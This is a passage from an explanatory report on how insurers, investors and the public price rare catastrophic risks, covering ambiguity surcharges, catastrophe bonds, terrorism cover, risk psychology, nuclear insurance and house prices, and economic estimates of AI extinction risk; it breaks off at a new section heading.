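*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) also reports a survey of underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. The survey received 171 replies from 43 companies. In one set of questions, the best estimate was a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average answers imply the following premiums.

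| Hazard | Known probability and loss | Disputed probability, loss anywhere from $0 to $2 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $27,000 | 1.7 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $29,400 | 1.5 |
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $32,300 | 1.8 |

Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, showed the same pattern. For a defective product, they charged twice as much when both the probability and the loss were uncertain. In interviews, they said they would probably still cover a risk if experts merely disagreed about it, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact.

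The quotations were hypothetical, and only 9% of the reinsurers replied. The questionnaires also supplied a best estimate and included no event rarer than 1 in 1,000. An insurer of a technology that has never failed may have no best estimate to start from, so the ratios probably understate the difficulty of pricing such a risk.

### The winner's curse

Competition gives insurers another reason to add a surcharge. Suppose the true expected loss is $10 million a year, and five insurers estimate it at $4 million, $7 million, $10 million, $13 million and $16 million. Their estimates are right on average. But if each charges its own estimate, the customer buys from the insurer that estimated $4 million, which then loses an average of $6 million a year. This is called the winner's curse, because the insurer that wins the business is likely to be the one that underestimated the loss the most.

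An insurer that understands this adds a margin, which should grow with the disagreement between the estimates. Hogarth and Kunreuther cited this as a possible reason for high prices under ambiguity. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that newcomers may instead underprice their policies to win customers and collect data. That can work for small, frequent claims, because the insurer learns from them quickly. But an underpriced policy for a rare catastrophe can look profitable for decades.

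### Replacing the missing records

Insurers use catastrophe models for earthquakes and hurricanes. An earthquake model starts with a long list of possible earthquakes, each with a yearly probability estimated from geological evidence and past events. For each earthquake, the model calculates the shaking at every insured address and the likely damage to the building there, based on its type. It then applies the terms of each policy to calculate the claims. The results give the expected yearly loss and the chance that claims will exceed any chosen amount.

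Kunreuther reported that the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, although only of medium intensity, caused considerably more damage than the models had predicted. It cost insurers $12.5 billion. Modelers could at least use the damage to correct their assumptions about buildings, which they cannot do for an accident that has never happened.

Engineers handle that problem with fault trees, which break an accident into smaller failures that do have records. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, it loses all power about once in 9,000 years. The flood at Fukushima disabled most of the backup generators together. A fault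 tree can include shared causes, but only those that an engineer has thought of.

The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study for the American government, was the most famous early use of the method. It put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year. Trout cited a 1981 study that inferred a chance of about 1 in 400 from insurance premiums, and a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is the best evidence that insurers can estimate a rare technological risk better than official experts. But the insurers may have thought the probability was much lower and added a surcharge to their premiums that happened to offset the engineers' optimism.

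When analysts can't build a fault tree, they can use expert elicitation, which means asking experts for probabilities and combining the answers. Some versions give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The method of combining the answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. If one expert puts the annual probability of a loss at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100,000. For a $10 billion loss, the expected cost is about $5 million a year using the ordinary average and $100,000 using the geometric mean. The experts on pathogen research disagreed by far more than the two in this example.

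Models don't help insurers price losses that nobody thought to include. Life insurers plan for epidemics, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. They lost heavily, partly because courts ruled that some policies covered pandemics when the insurers thought they had excluded them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, concluded that insurers price the dangers they recognise fairly well but fail to price those they have not imagined.

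That distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. Cyber insurers also lost money during the pandemic, and Trout counts this as a failure to foresee the pandemic's effects, not a failure to price cyberattacks. Cyber insurers have also succeeded partly because their policies exclude or limit the largest losses. Nuclear insurers' payouts are limited too, so neither group has had to price the worst case.

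### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass catastrophe risk to investors with a catastrophe bond. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against a Florida hurricane. A separate company sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe assets. Each year, investors receive the interest on those assets plus perhaps $6 million from the insurer. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer takes the $100 million. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond ends, typically after about three years.

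If the modeled expected loss is 2% a year, the investors are earning three times that. They may trust the model and want a large reward for bearing the risk, or they may suspect the true figure is closer to 4%. The price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The price also isn't independent of the model, because investors usually see the modelers' estimate before they buy.

For a very rare event, the price is an even poorer guide to the probability. Suppose investors would cover the $10 billion plant for 2% a year, or $200 million, much less than the stand-alone insurer would charge, because each investor puts only a small part of his wealth at risk. The expected loss is 0.1% a year if the annual chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, and 0.001% if it is 1 in 100,000. Either is a small part of the 2%, so investors whose estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 100 could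 accept almost the same price.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane seldom affects the rest of their savings. A pandemic can also bring down share prices, and *Insurability of pandemic risks* shows that this connection affects the price of cover. The World Bank still sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. The bonds paid out in 2020, but only after COVID-19 had spread around the world, because the contract required the outbreak to meet several conditions.

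### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September then cost them $32.5 billion, the largest insured loss in history at the time. Kousky reported that Warren Buffett, whose company owned the reinsurer General Re, told his shareholders that it had "overlooked or dismissed" the possibility of terrorism losses on that scale. Insurers knew about terrorism from earlier attacks but had failed to consider how large the loss could be.

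Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reported that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Some of the general increase probably reflected a shortage of capital after insurers' large payouts. Prices often rise after a disaster even if nobody has changed their view of the risk. Terrorism was also unusually hard to model, because attackers adapt to security measures and governments keep much of the relevant information secret.

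Developers had trouble borrowing for large buildings without terrorism cover, and in November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer the cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the cost of a large attack. Under the 2019 extension, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The scheme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year across the whole industry.

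In 1993, Kunreuther and colleagues had suggested a similar division for earthquakes, in which the government would charge insurers a fee to cover losses above a limit such as $10 billion. Insurers and the British government set up a terrorism scheme, Pool Re, the same year after IRA bombings in London. It charges insurers for reinsurance and pays the Treasury for its guarantee. The American government charges insurers nothing in advance, though after an attack it can recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. Insurers therefore sell terrorism cover again, but neither they nor the government has had to price the risk of the largest attacks.

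## How do people judge very small probabilities?

A family living near a chemical plant may have to estimate the chance of an accident, interpret a probability the company publishes, and decide whether to buy insurance or move away. Psychologists have found different mistakes in each task. People overestimate some rare dangers, and they see little difference between one very small probability and another. When they have to act, some ignore a small risk and others pay far more than its expected cost to avoid it.

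### Estimating a risk

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge how often 41 causes of death occurred. The participants overestimated rare causes such as tornadoes and botulism and underestimated common ones such as diabetes and stroke. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

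One explanation is the availability heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge an event to be more frequent if they can easily recall examples. Newspapers report deaths from tornadoes but seldom deaths from asthma, so tornado deaths are easier to recall. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, noted that the heuristic also affects who buys insurance. People on flood plains are far less likely to insure if there has been no recent flood, although the danger is much the same. After an earthquake, the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply and then falls as memories fade.

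### Making sense of a stated figure

People told that a plant has a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal accident each year may have no idea whether that is good. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether laypeople could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when the chances of a serious accident differed by orders of magnitude. The probabilities alone were not enough, so the paper also tested comparisons with other risks, such as deaths in car accidents. It concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge the difference between two low probabilities. The most useful comparisons described situations at several points on the probability scale, so that people could draw on their own feelings about those risks.

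A leaflet might show the plant's 1 in 1 million risk between two familiar annual risks for Americans, dying in a road accident (about 1 in 8,000) and being killed by lightning (less than 1 in 10 million). A plant with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would instead appear close to the road accident risk.

Kunreuther and colleagues explained their results with Christopher Hsee's concept of evaluability. People give little weight to a number if they can't tell on its own whether it is good or bad. Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and an intact cover, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When each person saw only one dictionary, the intact one got higher offers, because people did not know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Residents usually hear about one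 plant at a time, like the people who saw only one dictionary.

### How stated odds affect choices

Even people who understand a probability may not act in proportion to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described this with a decision weight, a number that measures how much an outcome affects a choice. For a loss with probability *p*, the weight is

*w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)*.

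If *δ* were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *δ* at 0.69 for losses, which gives the following weights.

| Chance of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.77 | 0.9 |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000. If we apply only the weight Tversky and Kahneman estimated for that probability, a person would pay about $8,400 to avoid the risk. They also estimated that the pain of a loss grows a little more slowly than its size, in proportion to the loss raised to the power 0.88. This adjustment reduces the payment to about $4,400, still more than four times the expected cost.

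These estimates come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and certain amounts. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4, the median student would have accepted a certain loss of $14. But Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability below 1% and claimed a good fit only between 5% and 95%, so the weight for 1 in 1,000 is an extrapolation. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

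Some direct evidence comes from a choice involving a 1 in 1,000 chance. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's first paper on prospect theory, published in 1979, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated questions from that paper with about 4,100 people in 19 countries and reproduced most of the original findings, although some effects were weaker.

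### Learning the odds from experience

People often have to learn about a risk from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a parent who reads that a childhood vaccine causes a seizure in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor who knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure may worry less.

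The researchers gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons, each of which showed a random outcome when clicked. They could click each button as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

| Choice | Took the second option after reading the odds | Took the second option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
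| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of winning 3, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome, whether a gain or a loss, mattered less than its probability warranted, mainly because they stopped sampling early. They typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% probability fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time. In the first choice, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

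This need not contradict prospect theory. People who read the odds know that the rare outcome can happen and give it extra weight, but those who sample only a few times may never learn that it exists. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the difference. Some of the difference remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds. In choices between a risky option and a safe one, people also seemed to weight probabilities differently after learning them from experience rather than reading them.

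If a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, 97% of people who watched for 30 years would never see it. A plant's managers may know the official estimate, but they have also worked for decades without an accident, which suggests to them that their precautions are sufficient. If they respond as the students did, they will take too little care, and the next accident may lead the public to overreact.

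### Who buys insurance against rare losses

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which people bought more insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. Suppose one policy covers a 1 in 4 chance of losing $4 and another covers a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000, and each costs $1. In standard theory, a cautious person has more reason to buy the second, because the larger loss is harder to bear, but the participants tended to prefer policies like the first.

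The researchers offered two explanations. A loss of $1,000 may feel less than 250 times as bad as a loss of $4, or people may refuse to protect themselves against anything whose probability falls below some threshold. But the result does not match all behavior outside the laboratory. Many households accept a deductible, so they pay for small losses themselves while the insurer covers large ones.

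An average bid can hide how sharply people differ in their responses to small probabilities. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was four cents. Some people bid nothing, and others bid far more than four cents. The split persisted over 50 rounds when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. If, for example, half of the participants bid nothing and half bid 80 cents, the average would equal the expected loss of 40 cents, even though nobody bid that amount.

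*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found the same split with larger sums and smaller probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Ambiguity therefore raised what buyers would pay as well as what the actuaries charged.

Ignoring a rare risk may sometimes be sensible. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) pointed out that finding the risk's true probability takes time and effort. If an insurance policy is worth $20 more to a homeowner than its price, but finding that out would take $50 worth of her time, she is better off not looking into it. Insurers and regulators could save her some of that time by giving her the information.

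### Dread and unfamiliarity

Nuclear power frightens people more than driving does, and the insurance experiments don't explain why. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) discussed this question in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*. In one of their studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

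The researchers also asked people to rate the qualities of each hazard, and the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if people saw it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harmed. It scored high on unfamiliarity if they saw it as new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they rated it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

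Lay people ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items even though they gave it the lowest death toll for an ordinary year. Many of them guessed that a disastrous year could kill 10,000 people or more. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. A count of past deaths leaves out disasters that have not yet happened, so the lay ranking may partly reflect a tail risk that such a count misses. The public's guess about the size of the disaster could still be wrong.

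Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the ratings online with American participants and reported in 2016 that the two dimensions had changed little. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the method works mainly for averages. Dread explains why the average person fears nuclear power more than bicycles much better than it explains why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does.

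### When feelings replace the odds

Strong feelings may also make people less attentive to probability, which Sunstein called probability neglect. He argued that frightened people give the odds much less weight than they should, though they don't ignore them altogether. It may be reasonable to pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900, but it makes little sense to pay that much when the risk is 1 in 100,000.

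Part of his evidence came from experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. Participants would typically pay $18 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20 and $1 to avoid a 1% chance. For a painful electric shock, the amounts were $10 and $7, so a 99-fold difference in probability changed the amount by only $3. In another experiment, most participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of either.

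Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments, tested the question about the kiss on thousands of people and reported in 2018 that the effect did not appear. The project did not repeat the shock experiment. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also reported probability neglect among law students, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1 million for others. There is therefore evidence for probability neglect besides the kiss experiment, but the stronger claim that vivid emotion causes it now has less support.

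People can also be insensitive to the number of victims. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They valued a programme more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, apparently because they responded to the share of the camp's people saved.

For tail risks, people's diminishing sensitivity to larger losses counteracts their overweighting of small probabilities. If people felt deaths as they felt money losses in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, an accident that killed 1 million people would seem about 440 times as bad as one that killed 1,000, instead of 1,000 times as bad. Public concern about a rare catastrophe could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which error is larger.

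### What expected deaths leave out

The public can disagree with experts about a risk without being wrong. Fischhoff's *Risk*, a guide to such controversies written for a committee of the US National Research Council, treats the definition of risk as part of the dispute. If experts mean expected deaths, and residents also mean who chose the danger and who profits from it, the two groups can agree on every number and still rank two hazards differently.

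Consent is the clearest example. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Skiers can avoid the risk by giving up the sport, but a family downwind of a plant may be unable to move. Fairness also matters, because if a plant's owners live far away and keep the profits, its neighbours can reasonably object to a risk they would accept from a hospital serving the town.

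Sunstein accepted that ordinary people sometimes care about values that experts disregard, but denied that this justifies ignoring probability. A resident who never consented to a plant still has a stronger complaint if its yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 1 million. Consent and fairness can explain why people give an imposed risk more weight, but they don't justify judging the risk almost the same after a large change in its probability.

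He made an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability, when people might do well to focus on the worst outcome. This exception could cover many new technologies, but even a rough range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, gives people some reason not to treat the worst case as likely.

According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), many residents of places being considered for nuclear waste facilities tend to dismiss the risk as negligible.

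### Expert mistakes

Experts have better information about most hazards, but they too get little feedback on events that almost never happen. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported the difference. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

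Chemical companies made a similar error before the Bhopal gas leak. They thought such an accident so unlikely that they gave it no attention, according to *High Stakes Decision Making*.

Experts can also overlook what an analysis omits. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several branches, the share of failures assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but participants raised it only to 14%. Professional mechanics also underestimated the missing causes. An engineer reviewing a reactor's fault tree could make the same mistake, with much worse consequences.

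### Judging an AI catastrophe

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability, and people's estimates depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the group's medians are inconsistent.

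Experts also disagree with skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. People who accurately forecast events a year or two away may not be as accurate about an event that has never happened.

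Ordinary people seem less preoccupied with extinction than the public debate might suggest. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with about 10,800 Americans and Britons. Participants worried more about present harms from AI, such as bias and misinformation, than about a future catastrophe. Reading about the catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about the present harms.

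The institute that ran the tournament also tested two ways of asking the public how likely extinction from AI is. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their typical answer was well under 1 in 1 million. The examples may have helped people express beliefs that are hard to state as percentages, as the comparisons did for the chemical plants, or they may just have led people to give small numbers. A regulator who used these answers to set a fee for expected harm would charge more than 10,000 times as much based on the percentage answers as on the "1 in X" answers.

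## What would the public pay, or accept, for a tail risk?

People who struggle to estimate a probability may still know what they would pay to be safer. Economists define willingness to pay as the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. They also study the least a person would accept in return for living with a hazard.

Researchers can estimate these sums by asking people in a survey, which assumes that people understand the risk and would give the same answer if they really had to pay. Researchers can also look at how people spend their own money, for example by comparing the prices of houses near a nuclear plant with those farther away. House buyers have a strong reason to think carefully, but the price difference shows what they would pay to avoid the risk only if they know about the hazard and nothing else explains the difference.

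### Paying for nuclear accident cover

In 2001 Swiss nuclear operators carried 0.7 billion Swiss francs (about $470 million) of liability insurance. Schneider and Zweifel (2004), in *How Much Internalization of Nuclear Risk Through Liability Insurance?*, studied whether households would accept higher electricity prices if operators had to carry more insurance. They interviewed 391 people face to face in German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made 14 choices between the existing electricity supply and an alternative.

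| | Existing supply | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Current price | The same, or 10%, 30% or 60% higher |
| Blackouts per year | 2 | 2 or 14 |
| Waste disposal | Unresolved problems | Unresolved or solved |
| Largest possible damage from an accident | 200 billion francs | 0.1, 10, 100 or 200 billion francs |
| Share of the damage insured | 1% | 1%, 20%, 50% or 100% |

Someone who accepts a 10% higher price for more cover but refuses a 30% higher one values the extra cover at between those two increases. Schneider and Zweifel used a statistical model to combine about 4,100 such choices. They preferred this to asking people directly how much they would pay, because people who think only about a price may forget what else they could do with the money.

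The median person would pay 0.14 US cents more per kilowatt-hour for each extra percentage point of insurance cover. That is about 1.3% of the electricity price, or 12 francs a year on a typical bill of 950 francs. People valued extra cover less the more they already had, and saw almost no value in it once insurance covered about 95% of the damage.

Schneider and Zweifel estimated that raising the required cover to 4 billion francs would be worth 0.40 cents per kilowatt-hour to consumers and would cost 0.008 cents. This 50-to-1 ratio is less certain than it looks. The cost came from a companion study that fitted a log-logistic curve to possible losses, and such curves gave very unstable estimates of the American nuclear subsidy. The benefit also seems high, because if the largest possible loss is 200 billion francs, the change adds only 1.65 percentage points of cover, worth about 0.23 cents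 at the median rate. But the cover would still be worth buying at ten times the estimated cost.

The answers are harder to interpret as evidence about risk. The choices did not include the probability of an accident, because experts disagreed about it. Respondents instead compared their own estimate with the experts', and 72% thought a severe accident was more likely than the experts did. In theory these people should be willing to pay more for cover, and they were, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also implied that the most educated respondents, about 30 people, would pay to have less cover, which is hard to believe. Schneider and Zweifel acknowledged that some people may have expected the government to compensate victims anyway.

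### Accepting a nuclear waste site

In 1993 the Swiss authorities were considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for nuclear waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents whether they would accept it, and about 51% said yes. When they asked again with a yearly payment to each resident, about 25% said yes. The payment was worth around six weeks of an average Swiss salary, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013).

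Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the offer of money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. If residents had only been weighing costs and benefits, the money should have increased support. They knew the waste had to go somewhere, and many felt obliged to take their share. Payment made accepting the waste a way of selling their safety, which people may not want to do even if they would accept the waste as a favour to their country.

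Another explanation is that residents took the payment as a sign of danger, reasoning that a harmless facility wouldn't need one. When asked, only about 6% of them saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. That is evidence against this explanation, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. Residents who refused also received a higher offer, and only one accepted, so it's unlikely that they were holding out for more money.

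The survey's offers were hypothetical, and someone who has just agreed to take the waste for nothing may refuse money to avoid looking greedy. The village voted for the site in 1994, after the developer had offered real payments. So the survey doesn't prove that compensation always backfires, though it suggests that a government can't find the public's price by raising its offer until half the residents accept.

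### House prices after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, economists studied how house prices change when people suddenly have to think about a nuclear disaster. Most studies compared price changes near nuclear plants with those farther away, so that a national boom or slump would affect both groups.

| Country | What researchers measured | Change near nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Home prices | About 3.5% lower, and the fall persisted |
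| Germany | Home prices | 4.9% lower near plants that had been running, and 9.8% near those that closed |
| Switzerland | Apartment rents | 2.3% lower |
| China | Land prices within 40 km | About 18% lower after a month, but later no clear difference |
| United States | Home prices | No fall relative to other homes |

The German figures come from Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka (2017), in *Nuclear Power Plant Closures and Local Housing Values*. Germany shut nearly half of its nuclear plants soon after the accident. House prices near the closed plants did worse than prices near plants that were still running, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of an accident had driven them. Closing a plant removes jobs as well as a hazard, and Bauer and colleagues concluded that the economic damage mattered more.

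Britain had no such wave of closures. Coulomb and Zylberberg (2016) studied individual home sales in England and Wales from 2007 to 2014. They interpreted the lasting 3.5% fall in prices as a change in how people saw nuclear risk. Within a neighbourhood, expensive homes lost the most value.

The accident did not make the British reactors more dangerous, but it could have taught buyers something about the risk, for example that one flood can disable most of a plant's backup generators. Whether the price fall was a reasonable response depends on its size. Suppose an accident would make a house worthless and buyers discount future losses at 5% a year. A price fall of 3.5% then means that they had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of such an accident by about 1 in 550. That increase is much larger than the Rasmussen Report's entire estimate of the chance of serious core damage, which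 was 1 in 20,000, and most such accidents would not make every house nearby worthless. Buyers may have feared for their health as well as their money, or they may have been more frightened than the evidence justified. Even a buyer who was not frightened would offer less if he expected to sell the house later to someone who was.

The availability heuristic more easily explains the recovery in China. Land prices returned towards normal as the news faded, although the reactors were still there. In the United States, *U.S. housing prices and the Fukushima nuclear accident* found no evidence that people had reassessed the risk. House prices would look the same whether Americans had taken the risk into account long before, perhaps after Three Mile Island, or had paid no attention to it before or after Fukushima.

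### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculated what a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He didn't survey people but started from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

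The amount worth spending also depends on how much safety the money can buy. Jones's main case makes the following assumptions.

- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Safety work can remove at most half of this risk, or 0.5 percentage points.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- Only the lives of people alive today count.

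In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. This would cut the removable risk from 0.5% to about 0.17% and leave a total risk of 0.67%. If the starting risk were 0.5%, optimal spending would be 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

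These percentages appear too high for Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to subtract one year's spending from the benefit of ten years' spending. If it subtracted all ten years' spending, the main case would justify none, and any spending would be worthwhile only if the starting risk were at least about 2.4%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, though not for the next ten years alone. Large spending could therefore still be justified, but that depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows.

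Agencies also base the $10 million figure largely on choices about small risks, such as the extra wages people demand for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it may not apply to much larger risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to spend to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. Shulman and Thornley argued more broadly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

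### Reading interest rates

Investors might reveal what they expect from AI without anyone asking them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that they would do so through real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a simple model,

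*r ≈ ρ + m + γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the expected growth in consumption. The number *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, expecting growth of 5% a year instead of 1% raises the interest rate by eight percentage points. A 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it by two.

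In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper found that higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

Investors' reactions to new AI models do not fit this prediction well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bonds around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major models. In the July 2026 version, the yields, or returns, on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In the simple model, lower yields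 mean investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely.

Other economists think the simple model is wrong. Caleb Maresca's version, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. This could happen if AI enriches shareholders while everyone else expects to earn less and saves more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to medical treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save to afford them.

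The argument about extinction also has a weakness. Someone who expects the world to end could borrow heavily and spend the money, but he would be ruined if he were wrong. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the loan.

Even if rates did rise, investors might be expecting either disaster or extraordinary wealth. Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years. Investors who want 3% a year would normally pay $74 for it. If they think there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they will pay only about $67, and the yield rises to just over 4%. They would pay the same if they thought there was a 10% chance that AI would make everyone so rich that $100 no longer mattered. An earlier version of the bond paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), called these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and showed that asset prices cannot reveal which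 one investors expect.

### Why a bet on extinction can't pay out

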